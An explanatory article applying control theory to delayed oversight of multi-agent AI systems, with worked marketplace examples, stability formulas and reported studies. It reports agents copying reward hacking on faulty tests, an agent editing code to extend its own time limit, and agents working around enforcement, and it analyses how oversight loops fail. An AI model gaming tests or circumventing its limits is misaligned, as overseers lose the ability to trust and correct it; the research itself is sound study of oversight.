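# When delayed oversight makes multi-agent AI systems less stable

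## The oversight loop and two meanings of "less stable"

Oversight of a multi-agent AI system is a kind of feedback control. An overseer watches a population of AI agents, compares their behaviour with some target, and acts to close the gap. The agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, usually with a large language model that plans and then acts through software tools. The overseer may be another program, a second model that checks the first, a team of people, or a regulator. Its corrections include penalising agents, limiting them, halting them, and fixing false claims. These corrections always come somewhat late, because it takes time to notice behaviour, decide how to respond, and act. Control engineers have long known that late correction can cause oscillation, and a few researchers have begun to ask whether the oversight of AI agents has the same weakness.

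### A marketplace and an old count

Suppose a thousand AI agents buy and sell in one online marketplace. The operator tolerates about 200 rule violations an hour, such as fake orders, because preventing every violation would also block a lot of honest trade. An automated overseer counts the violations and sets an hourly limit on how many offers each agent may post. The limit is tighter than normal if the count was above 200 and looser if it was below. Each limit takes effect three hours after the count it is based on.

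Two numbers fix how the example runs. Agents mostly repeat what they did an hour ago, so four-fifths of any departure from 200 carries over into the next hour. And the limit removes half as many violations as the excess in the old count, so that an excess of 100 brings a limit tight enough to remove 50. If *e*(t) is the excess in hour t, then

*e*(t) = 0.8 × *e*(t−1) − 0.5 × *e*(t−3).

In hour 0 a new trick catches on among the agents and violations jump to 300.

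| Hour | Violations, no overseer | Violations, with overseer | Count behind the limit | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 280 | 280 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 264 | 264 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 251 | 201 | 300 | −50 |
| 4 | 241 | 161 | 280 | −40 |
| 5 | 233 | 137 | 264 | −32 |
| 6 | 226 | 149 | 201 | −1 |
| 7 | 221 | 179 | 161 | +20 |
| 8 | 217 | 214 | 137 | +32 |
| 9 | 213 | 237 | 149 | +26 |
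| 10 | 211 | 240 | 179 | +11 |

By hour 3 violations are down to 201 and the problem is nearly over. The limit stays tight for two more hours because the overseer is only now receiving the high counts from hours 1 and 2, and violations fall to 137. The low counts then arrive after violations have already recovered, so the limit loosens, and violations are back at 240 by hour 10. Without an overseer, they would have drifted down towards 200 and never crossed it. The overseer is working correctly, in that every count was accurate and every correction was in the right direction for the hour the count came from.

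In the example, the *target* is 200 violations an hour. The new trick is a *disturbance*, a change in behaviour that comes from outside the loop of count and correction. The *delay* is the three hours between a change in behaviour and the moment the correction for it takes effect. The *gain* is how strongly the overseer corrects for a given deviation, here one half. The slide from 201 to 137 is *overshoot*, movement past the target because correction continues after it is no longer needed. The overseer follows a *proportional rule*, about the simplest kind of rule there is, setting each correction in proportion to the latest deviation it has observed.

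### Where the three hours go

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a widely used textbook, describe the basic loop of control engineering as sensing, computation and actuation. Oversight of agents has those same steps (measurement, decision and enforcement), with the agents themselves at both ends. Their behaviour starts the loop and their response to enforcement closes it. Each part takes its share of time, and the marketplace's three hours might divide like this:

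| Part of the loop | In the marketplace | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A fake order comes to light only when delivery fails | 30 min |
| Measurement | The overseer adds up an hour of violations | 60 min |
| Decision | The new limit waits for a sign-off | 30 min |
| Enforcement | The platform sends the limit to every agent | 15 min |
| Response | Agents finish open orders, then trade under the new limit | 45 min |

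Even if the decision were instant, a delay of two and a half hours would remain. No amount of engineering can remove all delay, because information from a feedback loop "can only affect future behavior", in the words of *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2015), a chapter of Donella Meadows's introduction to systems thinking.

In real deployments, people often do the measuring and deciding. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides the oversight of agents into three practices. Steering sets permissions and instructions before an agent starts, monitoring follows the agent while it runs, and auditing reconstructs afterwards what it did. Steering doesn't react to the agent's behaviour, so it cannot overshoot, but it also cannot respond to surprises. Monitoring can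 close the loop with a short delay if the person watching keeps up. Auditing closes it with a long delay, and Passi and Singh find that most research and many current systems focus mainly on auditing.

Human reviewers have a hard time keeping up with agents. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to say which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, perhaps half an hour's reading for one trivia question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than reviewers can check them, and recommends that organisations track how long requests sit in the approval queue. If each suspected violation needs a review, a surge in violations lengthens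 the queue, and the correction comes later just when the deviation is largest. The marketplace example leaves out this effect because its delay is fixed at three hours.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, argues for automated monitoring software that tracks agents as they act, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. Halting the agent is fast, but escalation puts the case back in the queue for human review.

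### Larger swings, or swings that never die out

People who say that oversight "destabilises" a system may mean that bounded disturbances can now produce unbounded errors, or only that the system damps disturbances less well. Åström and Murray distinguish the two. They call a loop stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, so a stable loop can still damp disturbances poorly.

In the milder meaning, oversight enlarges the swings of a system that still settles. In the marketplace in the table, for example, the overseer causes swings that shrink each round and eventually vanish. A single jump is a rather special test. If a new random shock hits the marketplace every hour instead, the typical deviation from 200 (its standard deviation) is 14 per cent larger with the overseer than without. The *amplification ratio*, the size of a swing with oversight divided by its size without, is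 therefore 1.14. This ratio depends on the gain as well as the delay. Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.2 with the same three-hour delay reduces the ratio to 0.89, which means the overseer now reduces the swings. The ratio falls to 0.63 if the gain stays at 0.5 and the delay is cut to one hour.

The ratio also depends on the frequency of the disturbance, and an average can hide this. *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson's lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH, derives the general rule that feedback multiplies a disturbance by 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the combined effect of the controller and the thing it controls at that frequency. Feedback amplifies the disturbance at frequencies where the magnitude of this factor exceeds one. In the marketplace at a gain of 0.5, the overseer roughly halves a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, so an operator who tested it only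 against daily traffic would think it excellent. But it almost triples a disturbance that repeats every ten hours, because the correction for each peak arrives near the following trough.

In the other, more serious sense, "less stable" means that oversight keeps a system from settling when it otherwise would. If the gain in the marketplace is raised to 0.8 and nothing else changes, violations fall to 79 after the jump to 300, then climb to 343, fall to 24 and climb to 412. The swings keep growing until the count reaches zero and can't fall any further. Violations then alternate indefinitely between zero and about 450 an hour, although the original disturbance would have faded within a day without oversight. With this delay and carry-over, the marketplace stops settling once the gain exceeds about 0.68.

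The two meanings call for different evidence. A few large swings after a shock do not show that a loop is unstable, and a loop that always settles may still do harm if ordinary disturbances arrive at a frequency it amplifies. Both judgements also need a comparison with no oversight. Åström and Murray mention the Wright brothers' aircraft, which was unstable by itself and flew only because the pilot corrected it continuously. Similarly, if bad behaviour in a population of agents spreads until something stops it, the population has no settled state for the overseer to disrupt, and late correction may well be better than none.

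A third complaint about oversight is that the system settles at the wrong level, which is a different fault. Suppose the new trick stays in use and adds 50 violations every hour. Without an overseer, the marketplace would end up at 450. With the original overseer, at a gain of 0.5, it settles at about 271, which is much better than 450 but still above 200. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, makes the same point about a model in which faulty agents keep pulling the others towards a false claim. The system can be stable and still have a lasting error at equilibrium. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* gives the everyday example of a thermostat set at 18°C in a leaky house, where the room levels off slightly below 18. Faster correction doesn't fix this fault, because the marketplace would settle at about 271 for any delay at which it settles at all. The fix is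 to change the setting or the rule.

### Why populations of AI agents raise the question

The same arithmetic would apply to a furnace, since it doesn't depend on the agents being intelligent. Agents make the problem more pressing partly because they are fast. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues point to automated trading, where competition has pushed trading programs to speeds their human overseers cannot match, and they expect more destabilising dynamics wherever fast-moving agents become common. The delay matters relative to how quickly behaviour changes. A three-hour delay is negligible if habits in the population shift over weeks, but far too long if they shift in minutes.

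Agents also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code that broke the rules could pass. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record held only honest work, 4 per cent did. Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When agents do copy one another, their errors are not independent and do not average out, so a disturbance can move much of the population at once. Agents that move together can oscillate without any overseer. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all rush to the cheapest seller, which raises its price and sends them all to the next one. An overseer of such a market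 adds a second loop, but it would be a mistake to blame the overseer for the whole swing.

How agents respond to enforcement also matters. In Vaid's experiments, a single line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. These agents act on the overseer's signal, and presumably they would act on an outdated one too. Agents may also work around enforcement rather than comply. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its research agent, the AI Scientist, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. An overseer in that position does not really know its own gain, because the same tightening can produce compliance one week and a workaround the next.

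There is little direct evidence that late correction destabilises AI agents. Vaid varied what the label on a cheat said but not when it arrived. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, does vary the delay and finds large swings, but only in an equation, which Itkin calls "a caricature, not a forecast", and in a simulation of 240 simple agents that are not language models. The paper on delayed verification does test language models, but Itkin says plainly that neither of its two studies establishes whether factual accuracy in such systems is stable in general. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that most work on unstable dynamics was confined to small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Much of the argument therefore rests on mathematics, which shows exactly what follows if a population obeys a given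 equation, and on the record of older systems that people correct late, such as national economies and stock markets.

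## How a late correction becomes an oscillation

The smallest model of late correction has two numbers in it, a gain and a delay. It leaves out the agents' own tendency to drift back to normal, which the marketplace example included, so a deviation stays where it is until the overseer moves it. If *x*(t) is the deviation from the target at time t, then

*x*′(t) = −k × *x*(t − T),

where *x*′(t) is the rate at which the deviation changes, T is the delay and k is the gain. The gain now has a unit. At 0.2 per hour, an overseer that observes an excess of 100 violations pushes violations down by 20 every hour for as long as it goes on observing that excess. Mathematicians call this a delay differential equation, because the present rate of change depends on a past value.

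### One jump, followed by hand

Suppose the delay is six hours and the gain is 1/6 per hour, and violations jump to 100 above the target at hour 0. The overseer does nothing for the first six hours because it is still receiving counts from before the jump. From hour 6 to hour 12 it observes an excess of 100 and pushes violations down by about 17 an hour, so they reach the target at hour 12. The overseer should stop correcting then, but the counts it is now receiving date from hours 6 to 12, when violations were still above the target, so it keeps pushing them down. By hour 18 they are 50 below the target. They then rise past the target and peak 24 above it around hour 32. Each swing is a little less than half the size of the one before, and the oscillation has almost disappeared after three or four days.

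A higher gain brings violations down sooner, but it also causes a larger overshoot, because the loop is still responding to old counts when violations reach the target. At some gain, the overshoot becomes as large as the deviation that caused it, and at that gain or higher, the loop never settles.

### Smooth return, shrinking swings, growing swings

The standard method is to assume that the deviation follows an exponential, *x*(t) = e^(λt), and solve the equation for λ. A negative real λ describes a smooth return to the target, while a complex λ describes an oscillation. The imaginary part of λ sets the frequency of the oscillation, and the real part determines whether the swings shrink (negative) or grow (positive).

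Putting the guess into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(λt) leaves λ = −k e^(−λT). Multiplying by T, and writing z for λT, gives

z e^z = −kT.

So the pattern of the response depends only on the product of the gain and the delay, kT. An overseer that halves its delay can double its gain and get the same pattern at twice the speed.

The minimum of z e^z over real z is −1/e, at z = −1. The deviation can therefore return smoothly only if kT is at most 1/e, about 0.37. If kT is larger, every solution is complex and the deviation oscillates.

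At the border between shrinking and growing swings the real part of λ is zero, so λ = iω for some frequency ω. The equation then splits into two:

0 = −k cos(ωT) and ω = k sin(ωT).

The first condition is first met at ωT = π/2, where the second gives ω = k. The stability boundary is therefore kT = π/2, about 1.57. Itkin derives the same threshold this way for a population under delayed punishment, which follows the same equation near equilibrium. Ohira and Ohira (2022), in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*, list both limits, 1/e and π/2, as known results for the simplest delay equation.

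The algebra also gives the period of a full cycle, 2π/ω, which at the border is exactly four delays. Violations take one delay to fall from their peak to the target. For the next delay, the overseer is still correcting for counts recorded during that fall, so it pushes violations exactly as far below the target as they had been above it. The return to the peak takes two more delays.

With a six-hour delay, the loop settles only if the gain is below about 0.26 per hour, and it settles smoothly only if the gain is below about 0.06 per hour.

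| Gain per hour | kT | After a single jump | Time between peaks | Each peak relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Smooth return, halving about every 8.5 hours | none | none |
| 0.17 | 1 | Shrinking swings | 28 hours | 0.22 |
| 0.26 | 1.57 | Swings of constant size | 24 hours | 1 |
| 0.33 | 2 | Growing swings | 22.5 hours | 1.9 |

For a given delay, the deviation eventually shrinks fastest at kT = 1/e, by a factor of about 2.7 per delay period. If the overseer raises its gain further, violations cross the target sooner but take longer to settle there.

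These regimes are harder to tell apart in live data than in a table. Hunt, Szymanski and Korniss (2012) simulated the equation with continual random shocks in *Network Coordination and Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays*. At kT = 0.2 there was no sustained oscillation, and at kT = 1.7 the swings grew without limit. At kT = 1.5 the loop was stable but kept oscillating indefinitely, because new shocks restarted swings that would otherwise have died out.

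In this equation, a much longer delay can't restore stability, even if the correction arrives so late that it is in step again. The condition z e^z = −kT has infinitely many complex solutions because the future of a delayed loop depends on a whole stretch of its past, and the full response is a sum over all of them. *Universal bifurcation scenarios in delay-differential equations with one delay* (2023) counts how many of these solutions grow at a given delay, and that number only rises as the delay gets longer. In the simplest case, a second growing oscillation joins the first at five times the critical delay and a third at nine times, and all of them persist at longer delays.

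### Correction in rounds

Many overseers don't act continuously. A nightly report triggers the next day's limits, or a verifier model comments after every round of a discussion. The equivalent equation is

*x*(t+1) = *x*(t) − b × *x*(t−d),

where t counts rounds, b is the fraction of the observed deviation that the overseer removes each round, and d is the age of the observation in rounds.

The same method works with *x*(t) = z^t as the guess. As *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting*, a mathematical study of harvested populations, points out, the test for stability changes a little: every solution z must now have magnitude below one. At the border z = e^(iθ), and the equation becomes z^d × (1 − z) = b. The magnitude of 1 − z is 2 sin(θ/2), which must equal b. The left side is a positive real number, as b is, for the first time when (d + ½)θ = π/2. The loop is therefore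 stable when b lies between 0 and

2 sin(π/(4d+2)),

and the period at the ceiling is 4d+2 rounds. Itkin derives this ceiling for a group of agents under delayed verification. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) has the same one in a different form, 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

| Age of the observation, d | Ceiling on b | Period at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 2 | 2 rounds |
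| 1 round | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 rounds | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 rounds | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

Removing exactly the observed deviation (b = 1) puts behaviour on target in a single round if the information is current. If the information is one round old (the row for d = 1), a deviation that starts at 100 runs through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and back to 100, forever. If it is two rounds old, the same rule makes the swings grow.

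The ceilings in rounds are close to those the continuous equation gives for a delay of d + ½. The extra half round comes from holding each correction for a full round before revising it. The continuous equation gives 0.286 instead of 0.285 at d = 5, and 0.628 instead of 0.618 at d = 2. It is badly wrong only at d = 0. So an overseer that works from fresh counts but revises its limits once a day still has an effective delay of about half a day.

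### Agents that also correct themselves

Populations of agents often drift back towards normal without help. A trick stops paying, or an operator patches it. If they do so at a rate a, the equation gains a term that acts without delay:

*x*′(t) = −a × *x*(t) − k × *x*(t − T).

When a is at least as large as k, no delay can make the swings grow. Suppose the deviation reaches M, its largest size so far. The overseer is reacting to an earlier deviation no larger than M, so even if its correction points in exactly the wrong direction, it pushes outward at a rate of at most kM. The agents pull inward at a rate of aM, which is at least as large, so the deviation can't grow beyond M.

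When k is larger than a, there is a critical delay. Setting λ = iω as before gives ω² = k² − a² and cos(ωT) = −a/k, so the critical delay is

arccos(−a/k) / √(k² − a²).

*Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) credits this result to Hayes, who published it in 1950. With k = 0.3 per hour and a = 0.1 per hour, the critical delay is about 6.8 hours. Without self-correction (a = 0), it is about 5.2 hours.

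Those two figures leave room for an unpleasant surprise. An overseer with a gain of 0.3 and a delay of six hours is stable as long as the agents correct themselves at 0.1 per hour. If an update to the agents makes them more persistent and a falls to zero, the same overseer with the same settings produces growing swings. Nobody has touched the oversight system, and a review of its code would find nothing wrong. (If a is negative, so that bad behaviour grows by itself, the overseer needs a minimum gain as well as a short enough delay.)

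Keeping k below a would avoid the problem, but it also limits how much the overseer can correct. Suppose something pushes violations up at a constant rate g. The deviation levels off at g/a without an overseer and at g/(a + k) with one. If k is no larger than a, the overseer can remove at most half of a lasting deviation. To remove more, an operator has to set k above a and accept a critical delay.

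The original marketplace fits the same pattern. Its agents carried 0.8 of any deviation into the next hour, and the three-hour delay corresponds to d = 2 because the update itself takes one of those hours. For d = 2 and a carry-over of c, Itkin gives an exact ceiling on the gain of ½(√(c² + 4) − c). At c = 0.8 the ceiling is 0.677, which matches the gain of about 0.68 beyond which the marketplace stopped settling. The harvesting study includes a cruder condition, which is that the loop is stable at any delay if the carry-over and the gain add up to less than one. The marketplace is therefore stable at any delay if the gain is below 0.2.

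The stability margin is how much the gain or the delay can increase before the loop becomes unstable. At the marketplace's gain of 0.5, the margin is small. If approvals slow down by one hour, to four hours, the ceiling on gain is 0.53 and the loop barely settles. If they slow down by two hours, to five, the ceiling drops to 0.45, and the loop doesn't settle because its gain is above that limit.

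All this assumes that a, k and T are constant. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) notes that adding self-correction to a stable loop always leaves it stable when the coefficients are constant, but can make it unstable in more general equations. A population whose self-correction varies over time may therefore be less protected than its average rate of self-correction suggests.

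Ohira and Ohira study another case where the rates are not constant. In their equation, the self-correction keeps strengthening while the late correction fades, so the deviation eventually dies out whatever the delay. It can still swing widely first, and they find that the swings are largest at an intermediate delay.

### Larger swings in a loop that settles

A loop below its critical delay can still enlarge disturbances that come in regular waves, such as the daily rise and fall of traffic. Let a wave w(t) of frequency ω push the deviation up and down:

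*x*′(t) = −k × *x*(t − T) + w(t).

If the push has size W, the deviation without an overseer swings by W/ω. With the overseer, a swing of size X has to satisfy iωX = −k e^(−iωT) X + W, which makes it W/|iω + k e^(−iωT)|. Dividing the second by the first gives the amplification ratio:

R = ω / √(ω² + k² − 2kω sin(ωT)).

This is Johansson's rule, 1/(1 + *L*), with *L* = k e^(−iωT)/(iω). If the overseer has no delay (T = 0), the last term under the root vanishes and R is below one at every frequency, so the overseer never amplifies anything in this model. With a delay, R exceeds one at frequencies where 2ω sin(ωT) is larger than k.

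At kT = 1, the ratio peaks at about 3.1, for disturbances with a period of 4.5 times the delay. The table applies this to the overseer described at the start, which has a delay of six hours and a gain of 1/6 per hour.

| Disturbance repeats every | In delays | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 28 | 0.23 |
| 60 hours | 10 | 0.78 |
| 36 hours | 6 | 1.97 |
| 27 hours | 4.5 | 3.13 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 2.75 |
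| 18 hours | 3 | 1.58 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 0.95 |

This overseer reduces a weekly cycle in bad behaviour by more than three-quarters but nearly triples a daily one. With the same gain and no delay, it would reduce the daily cycle by about 16 per cent.

Lowering the gain to kT = 0.5 reduces the peak ratio to about 1.6, but the overseer then removes much less of the slow disturbances. A wave that repeats every 20 delays keeps 63 per cent of its size, up from 33 per cent at kT = 1. Even at kT = 1/e, where the system returns to its target after a single jump without oscillating, the loop enlarges some periodic disturbances by up to 39 per cent.

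The amplification won't go away because of what engineers call the waterbed effect, which *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains. For a broad class of loops, the logarithm of the amplification ratio adds up to zero across all frequencies, so lowering the ratio at some frequencies must raise it at others. The simple loop belongs to this class whenever its delay is greater than zero. The designer can still choose which frequencies are amplified, and amplification does little harm at frequencies where disturbances are small.

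Random shocks contain all frequencies at once, so they show the net effect. For a stream of independent shocks, Hunt and colleagues use an exact formula in which the variance of the deviation (its average squared size) is proportional to

T × (1 + sin kT) / (kT cos kT).

Without a delay, raising the gain k always lowers the variance, but with a delay T the variance is lowest at kT ≈ 0.74 and rises without limit as kT approaches π/2. For a six-hour delay, the best gain is about 0.12 per hour. At 0.25 per hour the loop is still stable, but the variance is about six times the minimum. The best gain is a little less than half the largest stable gain, so an operator who raises an overseer's gain until trouble appears will end up well above the best value.

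In this model, oversight at the best gain is always better than no oversight, because without correction random shocks add up and the system moves further and further from the target.

Once the delay passes a critical threshold, late adjustments make a network less stable than no adjustments at all. *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) reports simulations of 100 nodes that adjust to one another with a delay 20 per cent above the critical one. The variance grew exponentially with these late adjustments, but only in proportion to time without any. Making only a randomly chosen share of the adjustments was enough to stabilize the network, even with the same delay.

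### A fixed wait and a spread-out response

So far every correction has arrived exactly T hours late. Many real responses are spread out. Compare two review teams, each with an average delay of six hours. In the first, every correction takes effect after exactly six hours. The second picks cases from its pile at random, so that about 15 per cent of corrections take effect within the first hour and about 2 per cent take more than a day. Engineers call the second pattern an exponential lag, and one can write it with a second variable *y*, the lagged deviation that the correction actually responds to:

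*x*′(t) = −k × *y*(t) and *y*′(t) = (*x*(t) − *y*(t)) / T.

The exponential guess now leads to an ordinary quadratic, Tλ² + λ + k = 0, with solutions

λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 4kT)) / 2T.

If kT exceeds ¼, the square root is imaginary and the deviation oscillates, so the second team's loop starts to oscillate at a lower gain than the first team's. But the real part of the growth rate is then −1/(2T) whatever the gain, so the swings always shrink. At kT = 2, each peak is nearly twice the previous one under the fixed delay, but only about a tenth of it under the exponential lag. The lagged swings shrink because some of the second team's corrections are always nearly up to date, and these counter the swings that the late corrections amplify.

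The average lag alone therefore doesn't determine whether a loop is stable, but it does give a safe bound. Bernard and Crauste proved that if a loop settles with a fixed delay, it also settles with any spread of delays that has the same average, provided that very long delays are exponentially rare. An operator who knows only the average delay can therefore apply the π/2 rule to it and err on the side of caution. The average must be the mean, because the median approval time shown on a dashboard won't reflect the effect of a few very slow cases.

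It is risky to rely on the exponential lag's immunity, because measurement, decision and enforcement each add their own lag. If the six hours are split into two equal exponential lags in a row, a ceiling appears, and it falls towards the fixed-delay value as the six hours are split into more lags.

| Stages sharing a six-hour average | Ceiling on kT | Largest stable gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
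| 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| Fixed delay | 1.57 | 0.26 |

A short fixed wait has a similar effect. If one hour of the six is a fixed wait, say for an hourly report, and the other five are an exponential lag, the ceiling is about 1.03 per hour, still four times what a fixed six-hour delay allows. Long chains behave almost like a fixed delay because the variations in their stages tend to average out, so very few corrections get through quickly. The fixed-delay formula is therefore probably close to accurate, as well as safe, for an overseer with many sign-offs.

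### What the linear model leaves out

Each equation above is linear, so doubling the deviation doubles the correction. This is reasonable close to the target but can't hold for very large swings, because violations can't fall below zero and an overseer can't impose more than its harshest limit. Past the threshold, a linear model predicts swings that grow forever, which isn't possible in a real system.

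Itkin warns that the linear threshold doesn't prove the existence of a limit cycle, a lasting swing of bounded size. To see what happens beyond the threshold, Itkin simulated a small network of eight free agents and two that always held the correct value, with a verifier whose correction levels off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings first appeared at a gain 1.7 per cent above the predicted ceiling. The tested gains were about 3 per cent of the ceiling apart, so the simulation couldn't locate the onset more precisely. At a gain 25 per cent above the ceiling and a delay of two rounds, the swings repeated about every 9.4 rounds, compared with a predicted 9.7 at the threshold. The linear model therefore predicted the onset and period of the swings roughly correctly, but it didn't predict their size.

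The size of the oscillation depends on how strong the correction can get. In the extreme case, an overseer always pushes at full strength, down if the last count it received was above the target and up if it was below. It therefore keeps pushing the same way for the length of the delay after violations cross the target. If full strength changes violations by 20 an hour and the delay is six hours, violations overshoot the target by 120 in each direction, completing a cycle every 24 hours. A tiny initial disturbance ends in the same swing as a large one.

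A correction that levels off limits the damage because the correction per unit of deviation, called the effective gain, falls as the swings grow. Other kinds of nonlinearity give less regular results. Ohira and Ohira mention the Mackey–Glass equation, a delay model from physiology. As its delay increases, a smooth return to equilibrium gives way to damped oscillations, then lasting oscillations, then chaos. In Itkin's model of delayed punishment, by contrast, the swings just past the threshold are regular and bounded.

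An overseer that escalates is more worrying because its effective gain rises with the deviation. Suppose it responds with a gain of 0.2 per hour to an excess of 100 violations and 0.4 per hour to an excess of 1,000. With a six-hour delay, the loop is stable only if the gain stays below about 0.26 per hour. Small disturbances therefore die out, and a linear analysis near the target would correctly find the loop stable. But a large enough shock would push the gain above that limit, and the swings would grow. Trials with small shocks would not reveal this.

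## How fast oversight must act when bad behaviour spreads

The delay equations so far describe deviations that stay put or fade when nobody corrects them. Neither fits behaviour that agents copy from one another. If each cheating agent recruits others, the deviation grows until something stops it, and the equation needs a growth term:

*x*′(t) = g × *x*(t) − k × *x*(t − T).

The growth rate g is the rate at which affected agents recruit others minus the rate at which they give up the bad behaviour on their own. At g = 0.2 per hour, an uncorrected deviation doubles about every three and a half hours.

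### The longest delay a proportional rule can survive

The gain k has to exceed the growth rate g. While a deviation is growing, the overseer acts on a delayed count that is smaller than the current count *x*(t), so its correction is smaller than k × *x*(t). If k is below g, the correction is therefore always smaller than the growth.

The gain also has a ceiling, as it did without growth. The formula for agents that correct themselves, with −g in place of a, gives the critical delay:

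arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²).

For a given delay, the ceiling is the gain at which the critical delay equals that delay.

As the delay gets longer, the ceiling falls until it meets the floor. To find where they meet, write the deviation as *x*(t) = e^(gt) × *y*(t). The growth term cancels, which leaves

*y*′(t) = −k e^(−gT) × *y*(t − T).

This is the plain delay equation with a smaller gain. Under that equation, a deviation cannot shrink in the long run by more than a factor of e, about 2.7, per delay, whatever the gain. In the same time, e^(gt) grows by a factor of e^(gT). A proportional gain can therefore make the deviation die out only if gT is below 1, which means the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

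At g = 0.2 per hour, the limit is five hours:

| Delay | Workable gains per hour | Growth before the first correction | Gain with the fastest return | Deviation then halves about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.20 to 1.45 | × 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 hours |
| 2 hours | 0.20 to 0.66 | × 1.5 | 0.27 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 hours | 0.20 to 0.40 | × 1.8 | 0.22 | 5 hours |
| 4 hours | 0.20 to 0.28 | × 2.2 | 0.205 | 14 hours |
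| 5 hours | none | × 2.7 | none | never |

Spreading the corrections out over time doesn't remove the limit on delay. Without growth, an exponential lag put no upper limit on the gain k. With growth at rate g and an average lag T, the same substitution gives Tλ² + (1 − gT)λ + (k − g) = 0, and the deviation dies out only if k exceeds g and gT is below 1. The gain still has no upper limit, but with an average lag of five hours, as with a fixed delay of five hours, no gain makes the deviation die out.

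A rule that uses more than the latest count can work with longer delays, but no rule can prevent growth before the first correction takes effect.

### Too weak and too strong at nearly the same setting

With a four-hour delay, only gains from 0.20 to 0.28 are workable. The next table shows the deviation after one jump under three gains, as a percentage of the original jump.

| Hour | Gain 0.18 | Gain 0.24 | Gain 0.30 |
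|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| 8 | 335 | 282 | 228 |
| 12 | 447 | 254 | 74 |
| 16 | 572 | 159 | −153 |
| 20 | 722 | 34 | −295 |
| 24 | 907 | −79 | −238 |
| 36 | 1,784 | −132 | 370 |

With a gain of 0.18, the deviation keeps growing, and with 0.30 it oscillates in ever larger swings. Only the middle gain brings it back down, after it has nearly tripled.

The two faults are hard to tell apart early on. Eight hours after the jump, the deviation has more than doubled under all three gains, and an operator who saw this would probably raise the gain. That would be right in the first column but wrong in the third, and the operator won't know which case applies until around hour 12.

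Even the middle gain leaves little margin for error. If approvals take 25 minutes longer, the swings start to get larger. If the agents become a fifth more inclined to copy, raising g to 0.24, the correction no longer outpaces the growth.

When the gain k is close to the floor g, a steady push from outside also causes a large lasting deviation, equal to the push divided by k − g. At a gain of 0.24, ten extra violations an hour leave the marketplace 250 above its target. With a two-hour delay, the operator could set the gain to 0.5, and the same push would leave the marketplace 33 above.

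Like the earlier equations, this one is linear and holds only while few agents are affected, because growth slows once most of the recruitable agents have joined. Below the target, the model also assumes that good behaviour spreads as readily as bad, which may well be false. So the table is useful for estimating the start of an outbreak and the width of the safe range, but it is a poor guide to how an outbreak ends.

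### How fast cheating spreads between agents

The most detailed evidence on copying is Vaid's November 2026 study, a set of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents that worked alone on problems with a faulty test, 7 per cent cheated. In most of the team experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the shared record or changed their labels.

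A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. The 44 per cent starting point came from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not get it.

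Rejecting the cheats gave surprisingly little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows them a method for passing a test that every honest solution fails. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible, so in the equation this correction has a low gain however quickly it arrives. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

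Warnings had a larger effect. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. But a mistaken approval is evidently hard to undo. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

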